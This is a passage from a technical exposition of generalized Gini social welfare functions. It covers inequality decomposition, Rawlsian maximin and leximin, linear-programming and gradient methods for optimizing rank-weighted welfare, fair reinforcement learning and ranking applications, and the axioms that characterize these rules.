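The pairs are equal in size, so weighting by population share changes none of these figures. Replacing people's utilities with their group's average has the same effect as lossless transfers within the group, so it can raise a Gini score but never lower it. With share weights, splitting a group doesn't change the score if the parts have the same average, but can lower it otherwise.

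The Gini coefficient does not generally equal the sum of inequality within groups and inequality between groups. The gaps between the four people in A sum to 40. With the groups {1, 9} and {5, 13}, the gaps within groups sum to 16, and the gaps that remain after everyone receives their group's average also sum to 16. The remaining 8 comes from overlap, because the person with 9 belongs to the poorer group but has more than the person with 5 in the richer one. The groups {1, 5} and {9, 13} do not overlap, so the two parts, 8 and 32, sum to 40. Komarova (2026), in *Understanding Classical Decomposability of Inequality Measures*, traces this three-part division to work by Pyatt in 1976. She reports that, under the standard axioms, only the mean log deviation and the Theil index split exactly into within-group and between-group parts, each with its own way of weighting the groups.

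### Who counts as worst-off under maximin

Maximin ignores group sizes, so splitting the ninety people leaves its score at 4. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, finds this simplicity attractive because one needs to know only how the worst-off fare under each option, not how many people are in each class.

But maximin is very sensitive to differences that a group average hides. Suppose five of the ten people at the bottom have 0 and the other five have 8, so their average is still 4. When both are calculated over individuals, ordinary Gini welfare falls only from 8.86 to 8.84, while the maximin score falls from 4 to 0.

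The choice of groups can also reverse a maximin ranking. Suppose the four people rank in the same order under policies A, B = (3, 5, 7, 7) and C = (4, 4, 4, 4), and we apply maximin to the group averages.

| Groups, by position from the bottom | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four individuals | 1 | 3 | 4 | C |
| 1st with 2nd, 3rd with 4th | 3 | 4 | 4 | B and C |
| 1st with 3rd, 2nd with 4th | 5 | 5 | 4 | A and B |
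| 1st with 4th, 2nd with 3rd | 7 | 5 | 4 | A |

Rawls's difference principle requires inequalities to benefit the least advantaged as much as possible, and he meant the least advantaged to be a group. Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged?*, quote him as saying that they are not "literally the worst off individual". He intended the principle to aggregate to some degree within the group. He suggested drawing the line at half the median income and wealth, or at the average for unskilled workers, and admitted that the choice was "to a certain extent ad hoc". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, he later restricted the group to people who take a full part in economic cooperation, and left the needs of people with serious disabilities to other principles. The person with the lowest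 utility may therefore fall outside the group.

If the half-median line is applied to utilities, it is 5 in the population of a hundred, and the ten people at 4 are below it. In A the line is 3.5, and one person is below it. In B it is 3, and nobody is below it.

Tungodden and Vallentyne asked whether such a principle really differs from leximin. Suppose that the least advantaged are all those below the mean, and that their gains take absolute priority. One outcome then beats another whenever some member of this group, as either outcome defines it, gains and no member loses. Could (1, 99, 99) beat (2, 3, 4)? Two intermediate outcomes show that it cannot:

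- (2, 3, 4) beats (1.8, 1.9, 1.9), because everyone has more.
- (1.8, 1.9, 1.9) beats (1.5, 99, 99), because only the first person is below the mean in either outcome, and that person has more.
- (1.5, 99, 99) beats (1, 99, 99), because the first person has more and nobody has less.

If (1, 99, 99) also beat (2, 3, 4), the ranking would be cyclic. The same reasoning applies to any cutoff that, unless everyone is equal, always puts the worst-off in the group and the best-off outside it. With such a cutoff, Rawls's aggregation within the group never justifies lowering the minimum.

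To escape this result, Tungodden and Vallentyne draw the line a fixed distance above the lowest utility and add up everyone's utility below the line. With a distance of 5, B scores 22, A scores 18 and C scores 16, so B wins although C has the higher minimum. They worry that the line then differs between the two outcomes being compared. When they tried a common line instead, the rule produced circular rankings.

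Defining the group as a fixed share of the population also avoids the result. The poorest two people average 50.25 in (1.5, 99, 99) but 1.85 in (1.8, 1.9, 1.9), so the chain no longer holds. How much the worst-off count then depends on the share chosen. In the population of a hundred, the poorest tenth average 4, the poorest fifth 7 and the poorest half 8.8.

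## Computing and maximising the criterion

Scoring a distribution under a generalized Gini function takes one sort and one weighted sum. Sorting a million utilities needs about 20 million comparisons, which takes an ordinary computer a fraction of a second. With a short list of options, such as A, B and C, a planner can score each one and pick the best. But the options often form a continuous range, such as all the ways of dividing a budget, so the planner has to search for the maximum.

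Suppose a planner has ten hours of tuition to divide between two people. The first person gains 1 unit of utility per hour and the second gains m units, where m is at least 1. Whoever ends up worse off has a weight of 3/4, and the other has 1/4. If the second person gets h hours, the utilities are 10 − h and mh.

### A constraint for every assignment

The score is not linear in h, because the weights change hands when one person overtakes the other. But since W is the lowest weighted sum over all assignments of the weights, the planner can turn the search into a linear programme, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints that standard software solves quickly. The planner maximises a number z that must not exceed any of the weighted sums. With m = 2 there are two of them:

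- z ≤ ¾(10 − h) + ¼(2h) = 7.5 − 0.25h
- z ≤ ¼(10 − h) + ¾(2h) = 2.5 + 1.25h

The first limit falls as h rises and the second rises, so z is highest where they are equal, at h = 3⅓. Both people then have 6⅔.

The difficulty is that the number of constraints grows rapidly, from 24 for four people to about 3.6 million for ten and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty. *On solving linear programs with the ordered weighted averaging objective* (Ogryczak and Śliwiński, 2003) points out that the planner doesn't have to write them all down. The planner can start with a few constraints, solve the smaller problem and sort the resulting utilities to find the assignment of weights with the lowest weighted sum. If z satisfies the constraint for that assignment, it satisfies all the others too, and the solution is optimal. If it doesn't, the planner adds that constraint and solves again. Each round adds a new constraint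 and there are finitely many, so the process must end.

In the example, suppose the planner starts with only the second constraint. The best choice is to give all ten hours to the second person, with z = 15 and utilities of 0 and 20. Sorting the utilities puts the larger weight on the first person, so the true score is 5. After the planner adds the missing constraint, the next solution gives both people equal utility, and z and the true score are both 6⅔.

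### A compact linear programme

A second formulation avoids the assignments altogether. It uses the running totals Tₖ, the total utility of the k worst-off people, of which W is a weighted sum. Ogryczak and Śliwiński prove that each total is the answer to a small maximisation problem:

Tₖ = the largest value, over all numbers r, of kr − (sum over everyone of how far they fall short of r).

Raising r by one unit adds k to the first term and subtracts one unit for each person below r, so the expression increases until k people are below r. For the two worst-off people in A = (1, 5, 9, 13), setting r = 5 gives 2 × 5 − 4 = 6, which is the correct total, 1 + 5. Setting r = 3 gives 4, and r = 13 gives 2.

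Linear constraints require each shortfall to be at least r minus the person's utility, and at least zero. The planner then maximises the sum of the Tₖ expressions, each multiplied by the drop in weight from position k to the next. Because no drop is negative, maximising the sum raises each expression to its true value. The programme has one r for each k and one shortfall for each pair of a person and a k, so 100 people require 10,100 extra variables, compared with about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ assignments.

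Giving priority to the worse-off also makes the computation tractable. If the weights rise anywhere in the ranking, one of the coefficients is negative, and the programme could increase its objective without limit by choosing arbitrarily large shortfalls. The planner then needs variables restricted to 0 and 1, which are much harder to handle. *Robust Min-Max (Regret) Optimization using Ordered Weighted Averaging* (2023) proves that with weights favouring the better outcomes the problem is NP-hard, and that no fast algorithm can guarantee an approximate answer unless P = NP.

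Ogryczak and Śliwiński tested both formulations on simulated investment problems, treating the return in each of many equally likely scenarios as one person's utility. Generating constraints as needed worked best when there were few securities. With 5 securities, it handled 300 scenarios in 0.65 seconds on a 1990s desktop computer. With 200 securities and 100 scenarios, 12 of the 20 test problems ran out of time or had numerical difficulties. The compact programme was slower on small problems but more reliable, and its best version solved problems with 100 scenarios and 100 securities in under five minutes.

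Chassein and Goerigk, in *Alternative Formulations for the Ordered Weighted Averaging Objective*, later shrank the compact programme. They treat the worst case as the matching of weights to people with the smallest total, where matching weight w to a person with utility y adds wy. By linear programming duality, this total equals the largest sum one can reach by giving a number to each weight and each person, if the numbers for any weight w and any person with utility y add up to at most wy. For the utilities (2, 8) with weights 3/4 and 1/4, one can give the weights 1.5 and 0.5 and the people 0 and 1.5. These sum to 3.5, which is the Gini score. The method needs two extra numbers per person instead of one for every pair, and it ran up to nearly ten times faster in their tests.

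### Why the best division jumps

Dividing the ten hours requires neither programme, because only two divisions can be best. One equalises the utilities at 10m/(m + 1) each, and the other gives all ten hours to the second person and scores 10m/4.

| m | Score of the equal division | Score of giving all ten hours to the second person | Best utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6 | 3.75 | (6, 6) |
| 2 | 6.67 | 5 | (6.67, 6.67) |
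| 2.9 | 7.44 | 7.25 | (7.44, 7.44) |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.5 | tie |
| 3.1 | 7.56 | 7.75 | (0, 31) |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | (0, 40) |

The Gini rule makes the same choice as maximin when m is below 3 and the same choice as the utilitarian rule when m is above 3. Maximin equalises for every m, while the utilitarian rule gives everything to the second person as soon as m exceeds 1. Moving one more hour to the second person from the equal division takes 1 unit from the first person at a weight of 3/4 and gives the second m units at a weight of 1/4, so it raises Gini welfare only if m is above 3. Each later hour has the same effect, because the ranks don't change again and the returns don't diminish, so if moving one hour raises welfare, the rule moves all of them.

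In general, the threshold is the ratio of the two weights. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the second person would have to be more than nine times as productive to get everything.

Because of the jump, a small error in measuring m can greatly change people's outcomes while barely changing the score. If a planner believes that m is 3.1 when it is really 2.9, the score is only 0.19 lower than it could have been, but the first person has 0 instead of 7.44.

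With diminishing returns, the best division changes gradually instead of jumping. Suppose each person's utility grows with the square root of their hours, multiplied by m for the second person. The best division equalises the utilities only until m reaches about 1.73. Beyond that, hours move to the second person as m rises, reaching 5 hours at m = 3 and 6.4 at m = 4, but the first person is never left with nothing. Cousins notes that such problems stay tractable whenever utilities are concave in what people receive.

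With more people and constant returns, the rule can exclude some people and equalise the rest. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* gives an exact method for this case. It ranks people by productivity and considers groups of the most productive person, the two most productive, and so on. If everyone in a group gains equally, each hour raises welfare by the total weight on the group's positions divided by the sum of 1/productivity over its members.

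| Group that shares the hours equally in utility | Welfare gained per hour |
|---|---|
| Most productive person only | 0.25 |
| Top two | 0.43 |
| Top three | 0.52 |
| All four | 0.48 |

Under ordinary Gini weights, the best use of ten hours gives the three more productive people 9.23 each and the least productive person nothing, whereas maximin would give all four people 4.8. Although these weights put 7/16 on the worst-off position, they can still leave one person with zero if helping that person takes enough hours.

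### The saddle point

The threshold is 3 because the adversary's choice of weights is limited. Let v be the weight on the second person. If the adversary can mix the two assignments, it can choose any v from 1/4 to 3/4. An hour is worth 1 − v if it goes to the first person and mv if it goes to the second. These are equal when v = 1/(m + 1).

For m = 2 this is v = 1/3, which the adversary can choose. The planner then gains nothing by moving hours in either direction. At the equal division, both people have the same utility, so the adversary gains nothing by moving weight. These two choices form a saddle point, meaning that neither side can gain by deviating alone. For m = 4 the adversary would need v = 1/5, which is below the minimum. At v = 1/4 an hour is worth 1 if it goes to the second person and 0.75 if it goes to the first, so the planner gives the second person everything, and the adversary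 keeps as much weight as possible on the first.

Under maximin the adversary can choose any v from 0 to 1, so it can always reach 1/(m + 1), and the planner always equalises. Under the utilitarian rule v is fixed at 1/2, so the planner is indifferent only at m = 1. The Gini rule's weight set is wider than the utilitarian rule's and narrower than maximin's, so the Gini rule switches between their choices.

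The minimax theorem explains why the order of moves does not affect the score when both sides may randomise. It requires both sets of choices to be convex, at least one of them to be closed and bounded, and the payoff to be concave in the maximiser's choice and convex in the minimiser's. Cousins uses a version that Maurice Sion proved in 1958. In the example, if the adversary moves first with m = 2, the planner replies by giving all ten hours to one person, for a payoff of 10(1 − v) or 20v, whichever is larger. The adversary minimises the larger payoff by choosing v = 1/3, where both are 6⅔, the same score as when the planner moves first.

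Mixtures are essential here. Without them, an adversary who moved first could choose only v = 1/4 or v = 3/4. The adversary would pick 1/4, and the planner would get 7.5.

### Following the sorted weights

Many problems are too large for a linear programme, or involve utilities that depend on millions of adjustable parameters in a piece of software. The usual approach is to improve the current solution in small steps, which requires knowing which direction increases W. W has no single slope where two people are tied, but it always has a supergradient, a set of slopes defining a flat surface that touches W at the current point and never passes below it.

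The sorted weights are a supergradient. Let g be the assignment of weights that is worst for the current utilities y, so that the weighted sum g·y equals W(y). For any other utilities x, W(x) is the lowest sum over all assignments, so it is at most g·x. Subtracting gives

W(x) ≤ W(y) + g·(x − y).

Applying the weights set by the ranking at A to the vector (7, 7, 5, 3) gives a predicted score of 6.375. The actual score is 4.625, because the ranking of the people has changed. The prediction is exact as long as the ranking stays the same, and otherwise can only be too high.

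The planner can therefore sort the current utilities, hold the resulting weights fixed, take a small step that raises the weighted sum, and sort again. In the ten-hours example with m = 2, the slope is 1.25 per hour below the best division and −0.25 above it. Because the slope doesn't shrink towards zero near the maximum, the steps have to get smaller over time, or they will keep jumping back and forth across it.

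If the planner and adversary take turns playing full best responses, they may never converge. With m = 2 and the larger weight on the first person, the planner's best response gives that person all ten hours. The adversary then moves the larger weight to the second person, the planner gives that person all the hours, and the cycle repeats forever. If each side instead responds to the average of the other's past choices, the second person's average hours approach 3⅓ and average weight approaches 1/3, which is the saddle point. Cousins recommends a related family of methods, gradient ascent–descent, in which the planner takes small uphill steps and the adversary small downhill ones. For m = 4, even alternating full best responses settles after one round.

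### Learning fair policies

Siddique and colleagues brought this approach to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, in 2020. Their version gives each user a separate reward. At every update, it estimates each user's expected total reward, sorts the totals, and uses the sorted weights to combine each user's improvement direction.

Tests compared Gini versions of algorithms with the standard versions on three simulated tasks: protecting sea otters and the abalone they eat, controlling traffic lights for four roads, and sharing bandwidth among 16 computers. Each weight was half the one before it. In all three tasks the Gini versions had higher Gini scores and less inequality. In the conservation task they also raised the density of the scarcer species but lowered the average. In the traffic task the average waiting time worsened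 only to a limited extent.

In sequential decisions, the choice that is best overall may not be best for the current step alone. Suppose two people have 4 and 0 after the first day, and on the second day the planner can add (2, 2) or (0, 3). With weights of 3/4 for the worse-off person and 1/4 for the other, the totals (6, 2) score 3 and (4, 3) score 3.25, so a planner looking at both days picks (0, 3). A planner looking only at the second day picks (2, 2), which scores 2 against 0.75. Siddique and colleagues call this dynamic inconsistency, and it rules out the standard method of working backwards from the last step. They prove that it need not arise when the planner cares about long-run averages, provided the system can keep moving between its recurring states.

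One of their three algorithms maximises the expected Gini score because the Gini score of expected rewards is hard to compute in that setting. The expected score is never higher than the Gini score of expected rewards, so the algorithm maximises a lower bound on it. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rejects this substitute because it cannot guarantee that users fare equally well in expectation, and maximises the Gini score of expected returns instead. The two objectives differ in the same way as scoring a coin toss after or before it lands, as discussed earlier.

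Gini functions remain a common choice in this field, partly for practical reasons. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) covers them but excludes fairness concepts that don't work with gradient methods because they lead to integer programming. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also builds on Gini functions.

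### Rankings, lotteries and training programmes

Recommender systems decide which films or songs each user sees, and in what order. Do and Usunier used one Gini function for users' satisfaction and another for how much exposure each item gets. The compact linear programme was too large to use, because its size grows with the number of users times the square of the number of items, so a thousand of each gives about a billion variables. They instead smoothed the function slightly at its bends, which gives it a well-defined slope everywhere that a computer can find about as fast as it can sort. On film, music and dating-style data with up to 15,000 users and items, their method gave better trade-offs between users' satisfaction and equal exposure than the methods they compared it with.

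They also proved that maximising a Gini criterion with suitable weights can produce any ranking policy that no other policy beats on the running totals of both users and items. Maximising sums of powers or logarithms can't produce all of these policies in general. A planner who has not decided how much priority to give the worse-off can therefore explore all of them by varying the Gini weights.

Do and Usunier could minimise the Gini coefficient for items because total exposure is fixed. When the total can change, minimising the coefficient can give bad results. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (2026) compares fairness objectives for matching patients with donors, using each patient's chance of a match as the utility. A planner who minimised only the coefficient could accept an exchange that matches nobody, like the grid operator who cuts everybody's solar output.

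Planners often don't know in advance how much each person will benefit. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* studies a planner who hands out a fixed number of identical items, such as tutoring slots, in every round and sees the benefit only for people who receive one. Its algorithm keeps an upper estimate of each person's average benefit, finds the lottery that would be best if those estimates were correct, draws the winners and updates the estimates. The paper proves that the total welfare lost by not knowing the benefits in advance grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Simulations with 50 people and up to 256,000 rounds matched this for Gini functions, power means and Kolm's family. For Gini welfare, the loss was largest with about 20 items per round and zero with 50, when everyone gets one.

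When many agents choose at once, even working out the effect of a joint decision can take a lot of computation. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) proves that if several people gain together, the Gini score rises by at least the sum of the rises from each gain alone. A planner can therefore add up the separately computed rises without overstating the total. The bound is exact when nobody changes rank, but it can be very loose near equality. If everyone in C = (4, 4, 4, 4) gains one unit, the separate rises add up to only 0.25, while the score rises by 1.

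Fan and colleagues want to choose who gets job training so as to raise the average outcome of the worst-off share of people, but who belongs to that group depends on the policy. Dividing the formula for Tₖ by k gives the average of the k worst-off as a maximum over a cutoff r, so one can estimate the cutoff and the average together without first identifying the group. The method also provides valid margins of error for the welfare of the best policy. In their second simulation, modelled on the job-training experiment, the policy chosen for the bottom quarter raised low outcomes and reduced high ones much more than the policy chosen for ordinary Gini welfare did, which agreed with their first simulation. These comparisons treat income as utility, so they do not show how much the losses at the top matter to the people who bear them.

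## The axioms that separate Gini weights from maximin and leximin

A planner who judges job-training policies by applying any generalized Gini function other than maximin to incomes has to weigh gains against losses, such as a dollar gained near the bottom against a dollar lost near the top. Maximin and leximin require only a ranking of who is worse off than whom. The rules also differ over how large a loss a small gain to the worse-off can justify, and over whether people unaffected by a choice should influence it. Economists state such differences as axioms, general principles that a rule either satisfies or violates, and several theorems identify the only rules that satisfy a given list of axioms. In the two-person examples below, "the Gini rule" gives the worse-off person a weight of 3/4 and the other 1/4.

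### What each rule needs to compare

The Gini rule ranks (1, 6) above (2, 2), by 2.25 to 2. If we take the square root of every utility, it ranks (1, 2.45) below (1.41, 1.41), by 1.36 to 1.41. Square roots keep the utilities in the same order but change the gaps between them, so the Gini ranking must depend on the size of those gaps. Maximin prefers the equal outcome both times.

The Gini rule also needs comparable utility levels, because it sorts people by utility before attaching the weights. Moving the zero of one person's scale can therefore change its choice. In the earlier comparison, it ranks (4, 4) above (0, 9), by 4 to 2.25, but adding 10 to the first person's utility in both outcomes reverses the ranking, by 9.25 to 6.5. The utilitarian rule fails only the square-root test and maximin fails only this one, but the Gini rule fails both, so it needs more information than either.

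Even a ranking of utility gaps by size is not enough to apply the Gini rule, which depends on how many times larger one gap is than another. Moving from (2, 2) to (1, 6) takes 1 from one person and gives 4 to the other, while moving to (1, 4) takes 1 and gives 2. The gain exceeds the loss both times, and the gaps rank in the same order. Yet the Gini rule accepts the first move and rejects the second, which lowers the score from 2 to 1.75, because the gain has to be more than three times the loss.

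d’Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, make such requirements exact by asking which statements about utilities are meaningful. A ranking must then stay the same under every change to the numbers that preserves the meaningful statements. If only each person's own ranking of the options is meaningful, one may apply a different increasing function to each person's utilities. Three policies and four people, with no ties, then allow 6⁴ = 1,296 distinguishable situations. If levels are comparable between people, one may apply only a common increasing function, and the number of situations rises to 12!, or about 479 million. The Gini rule tolerates still fewer changes. One may add the same constant to every utility or multiply them all by the same positive number, an assumption that economists call cardinal full comparability.

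If utilities cannot be compared between people, anonymity makes all utility vectors equally good, as d'Aspremont and Gevers prove. For example, anonymity makes (1, 2) and (2, 1) equally good. Since each person's scale has its own zero and unit, we can replace the first person's utility u by 4u − 3 and the second person's by 2u − 2 without changing the ranking. This leaves (1, 2) as it was and turns (2, 1) into (5, 0), so (1, 2) and (5, 0) must be equally good too. Other rescalings show the same for other pairs.

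Comparisons of levels are easier to defend than comparisons of gains. d'Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, describes an approach called extended sympathy, in which someone asks whether they would rather be in one person's position under one policy or another person's under a different policy. The answers give a single ranking of all positions, which is all that maximin and leximin need. One way to compare gains is to count the smallest differences each person can notice, treating each as one unit. d'Aspremont quotes a counterexample by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. One voter ranks 98 other candidates between the two who are standing, and so distinguishes 99 steps between them. Another voter sorts all hundred candidates into two camps and distinguishes one step. The first voter makes finer distinctions but does not necessarily feel more strongly about the choice.

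Whether a ranking must stay the same when the scale changes is disputed. Sakamoto (2021), in *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion for Both Relative Inequality*, builds on work by Michael Morreau and John Weymark to argue that such requirements confuse a change of units with a change in well-being. At 100 yen to the dollar, incomes of (100, 500) in yen buy the same as (1, 5) in dollars, yet anyone who ignores the currency must conclude from the Pareto principle that (100, 500) is better. Attaching the unit to the numbers removes the confusion. A planner could then convert yen to dollars and add up the square roots of the dollar incomes without giving up comparability.

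If this is right, the reversal after taking square roots shows only that a planner has to know which scale measures well-being. One argument for Gini weights would also be weaker. Their rankings survive a common change of zero and unit, which counts strongly in their favour if the scale is arbitrary but much less if it is not.

### Hammond equity

Hammond equity, an axiom the economist Peter Hammond proposed in 1976, applies to changes that affect only two people. If the worse-off person gains and the better-off person loses but does not end up below the other, the change does not make things worse, however small the gain and however large the loss. The transfer principle covers only the case in which the gain equals the loss.

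Maximin and leximin rank the utilities (1, 2) above (0, 10) because the minimum is 1 instead of 0. The Gini rule ranks (1, 2) lower, with a score of 1.25 against 2.5. Under the Gini rule, a gain of 1 unit for the worse-off person justifies a loss of at most 3 units for the better-off person, and here the loss is 8.

Maximin is the only generalized Gini function that satisfies Hammond equity. If the second position has any positive weight, a large enough loss there outweighs a given gain at the bottom. If that position has zero weight, so do all higher positions, and the rule is maximin.

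d'Aspremont and Gevers call the absence of any limit on the loss controversial. The best defence is that the axiom mentions only levels. Someone who believes that gains and losses are not comparable between people has no basis for calling a loss of 8 large and a gain of 1 small.

Although the axiom concerns only two people at a time, repeated use of it affects everyone. Starting from A = (1, 5, 9, 13), each of these changes is at least as good as the outcome before it:

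- (2, 5, 9, 4): the worst-off person gains 1 and the best-off loses 9.
- (2.5, 5, 4, 4): the worst-off person gains 0.5 and the person with 9 loses 5.
- (3, 4, 4, 4): the worst-off person gains 0.5 and the person with 5 loses 1.

The strong Pareto principle ranks (4, 4, 4, 4) above (3, 4, 4, 4), so C beats A, although C's total is 16 and A's is 28. In a population of a million, the same method would let a tiny gain to one person justify large losses to everyone else, because it sets each person's loss against that gain separately. Someone who finds the axiom plausible for two people therefore has to decide whether it is also plausible for a million.

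Nakada and Sakamoto (2024), in *The Multi-Threshold Generalized Sufficientarianism and Level-Oligarchy*, cite Hammond's theorem that leximin is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and Hammond equity. Leximin's priority for the worst-off thus follows from Hammond equity, a principle about pairs of people, combined with the other two axioms.

Leximin violates continuity, the axiom that if every outcome in a sequence is at least as good as some fixed outcome, so is the limit of the sequence. It ranks (x, 2) above (0, 10) for every positive x, however small, but it ranks (0, 2) below (0, 10). A tiny error in measuring the worst-off person's utility can therefore reverse a ranking even when the other differences are large.

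The same example shows that no rule satisfies Hammond equity, strong Pareto and continuity together. Hammond equity and strong Pareto rank (0.001, 2) above (0, 10), and they still do if 0.001 is replaced by any smaller positive number. By continuity, (0, 2) must then be at least as good as (0, 10), which strong Pareto forbids. If one keeps Hammond equity and continuity but weakens strong Pareto to weak Pareto, the only anonymous rule left is maximin, which ranks (0, 2) and (0, 10) equally.

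### People whom the choice does not affect

Suppose two policies affect only two of three people, one giving them utilities (2, 8) and the other (4, 4). With the ordinary three-person Gini weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, which policy is better depends on the third person's utility, even though it is the same under both.

| Third person's utility | Score with (2, 8) | Score with (4, 4) | Better policy |
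|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.56 | 1.78 | (4, 4) |
| 7 | 4.33 | 4.33 | tie |
| 10 | 4.89 | 4.67 | (2, 8) |

Choosing (4, 4) takes 4 units from one person and gives the other 2, so it is worthwhile only if the gain has at least twice the weight of the loss. When the third person has 0, the other two occupy the second and third positions, whose weights are in the ratio 3 to 1. When the third person has 10, they occupy the first and second positions, and the ratio is only 5 to 3.

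The separability axiom rules out such switches by requiring that the ranking of two outcomes not depend on the utilities of people the choice doesn't affect. Leximin satisfies it and picks (4, 4) whatever the third person's utility is. The utilitarian rule also satisfies it and always picks (2, 8). Maximin violates it, because the policies tie when the third person has 0, but (4, 4) wins when that person has 10.

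People who care about relative inequality have a reason to accept the switch. With the third person at 0, choosing (4, 4) over (2, 8) cuts the sum of the pairwise gaps from 16 to 8. With the third person at 10, the sum falls only from 16 to 12, because the person who drops from 8 to 4 falls further behind the one with 10. Total utility falls by 2 in both cases, but the sum of the gaps falls twice as much when the third person is at 0.

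Critics reply that the choice does not affect the third person, and that the others' utilities already include any envy. Defenders of Gini weights can accept both points, because they value the pattern of well-being in its own right. The two sides then disagree about whether a planner should care about gaps between the people affected and someone who is not.

Nakada and Sakamoto report that some scholars defend separability because choices should not depend on past people or on plans that change for no reason. If the third person died long ago, a planner who counts the dead and uses the weights above would have to find out whether that life went better or worse than 7 before choosing for the living. If the planner ignores the dead, a death can reverse the choice. While a third person with 10 is alive, the planner prefers (2, 8) to (4, 4) for the other two. If that person dies before the policy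 takes effect, the two survivors have weights of 3/4 and 1/4, and the planner switches to (4, 4), which scores 4 against 3.5, even though what each survivor stands to gain or lose has not changed.

Gini weights satisfy a weaker axiom, rank-separability. If two outcomes have the same utility at some position in the ranking, changing that utility in both does not affect how they compare, as long as the order of positions stays the same. In the choice above, raising the third person from 10 to 20 does not affect the comparison, because this person is best off under both policies. Lowering the third person from 10 to 0 moves everyone to a new position, so the axiom does not apply.

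The following table compares the rules, taking Gini weights that are all positive and not all equal.

| Axiom | Utilitarian | Gini | Maximin | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Pareto | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Transfer principle | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Continuity | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Hammond equity | no | no | yes | yes |
| Separability (three or more people) | yes | no | no | yes |
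| Rank-separability | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ranking survives a different zero for each person | yes | no | no | no |
| Ranking survives any common increasing function | no | no | yes | yes |
| Ranking survives a common change of zero and unit | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### How the axioms lead to Gini weights

For two people, continuity, weak Pareto, anonymity and cardinal full comparability imply that a rule ranks distributions by a weighted sum of the lower and higher utilities. The weights depend only on which equal distribution (e, e) is exactly as good as (0, 1). Suppose that e = 1/4. Any pair (x, y) with x below y is the pair (0, 1) stretched by the factor y − x and then moved up by x, so it must be as good as an equal distribution of x + (y − x)/4, which is ¾x + ¼y. The transfer principle requires e to be at most 1/2, the utilitarian value, and maximin corresponds to e = 0.

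With three or more people, scaling one distribution and adding the same amount to everyone no longer produces all the others, so a further axiom is needed. Weymark used weak independence of income source, the axiom described earlier about adding the same vector to two ordered distributions. In d'Aspremont and Gevers's version for welfare rankings, this axiom, together with invariance to a common change of unit, continuity, weak Pareto and anonymity, allows only weighted sums with a fixed weight for each position. The transfer principle then ensures that the weights never rise from worse-off to better-off positions.

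The independence axiom keeps the rate of exchange between positions the same at every utility level. If (0, 4) is as good as (1, 1), then adding (3, 5) to both makes (3, 9) as good as (4, 6). In both comparisons, one unit at the bottom is worth three at the top.

Weymark's axiom requires all vectors to run from worst to best. Without this condition, the axiom would lead to the utilitarian rule. For example, subtracting 2 from the first person's utility and 6 from the second's turns (2, 8) into (0, 2) and (4, 6) into (2, 0). Anonymity makes (0, 2) and (2, 0) equally good, so (2, 8) and (4, 6) would have to be equally good as well. The same procedure would work for any two vectors with the same total. The condition rules out this subtraction because (2, 0) does not run from worst to best.

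In 1988 Udo Ebert derived the same family from rank-separability. Together with continuity, strong Pareto, anonymity, cardinal full comparability and the transfer principle, it allows only generalized Gini functions with positive weights. The result depends heavily on full comparability. Rank-weighted sums of exponentials also qualify if rankings must stay the same only when a common constant is added to all utilities, and rank-weighted sums of powers qualify if rankings must stay the same only under a common change of unit. These rules are related to those proposed by Cousins and by Araar and Duclos, and a planner who accepts Sakamoto's point about units has little reason to exclude them.

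Dropping rank-separability also widens the family. d'Aspremont and Gevers describe a theorem that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler first proved for choices under uncertainty. It requires continuity, weak Pareto, cardinal full comparability and convexity (a blend of two outcomes is at least as good as the worse of them). The rules that satisfy these axioms score each outcome by its lowest weighted sum over some fixed convex set of weights. The worst case over weights, which earlier sections described as an adversary's choice, thus follows from the axioms.

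Anonymity makes the weight set symmetric between people but does not guarantee that it is a permutahedron. Suppose a planner scores every outcome by its ordinary Gini welfare or by the average of its mean and its minimum, whichever is lower. A then scores 4, the average of its mean and minimum, while (1, 1, 1, 5) scores 1.25, its Gini welfare. This rule satisfies all these axioms, but no single list of weights reproduces it.

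### Separability leaves only the extremes

Full separability has a much more drastic effect. In *Leximin and utilitarian rules* (1978), Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers considered rankings for at least three people that satisfy strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and cardinal full comparability. Only three kinds of rule remain:

- leximin
- leximax, its mirror image, which gives the best-off absolute priority
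- rules that rank a larger total above a smaller one but may break ties in any way the axioms allow

A very mild equity axiom eliminates leximax. It requires that the worse-off person's interests prevail or tie in at least one conflict between two people. Apart from ties, this leaves only leximin and the utilitarian rule.

Restricting the available information also rules out utilitarianism. If a ranking may use only comparisons of levels, or only the order of the gaps between utilities, d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that leximin alone satisfies strong Pareto, separability, a weak form of anonymity and the mild equity axiom. They compare (4, 4, 4) with (1, 2, 8.5). The utilitarian rule ranks (4, 4, 4) higher, because 12 exceeds 11.5. If 8.5 rises to 10, the second total becomes 13 and the ranking reverses, even though the order of the gaps by size stays the same. Leximin's extreme priority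 for the worst-off can therefore come from a lack of information about gains as well as from a strong egalitarian principle such as Hammond equity.

Sakamoto regards the Deschamps–Gevers theorem as close to an impossibility result, since the utilitarian rule ignores distribution and leximin ignores the total. Weymark's functions avoid this dilemma by giving up separability. Another option is to keep separability and give up cardinal full comparability. A planner who adds square roots of utilities prefers (2, 8) to (4, 4), by 4.24 to 4, whatever utility a third person has. But subtracting 2 from every utility reverses the preference, since (0, 6) scores 2.45 and (2, 2) scores 2.83. Anyone who wants a moderate concern for the worse-off therefore has to accept rankings that depend either on the utilities of unaffected people or on where the utility scale starts.

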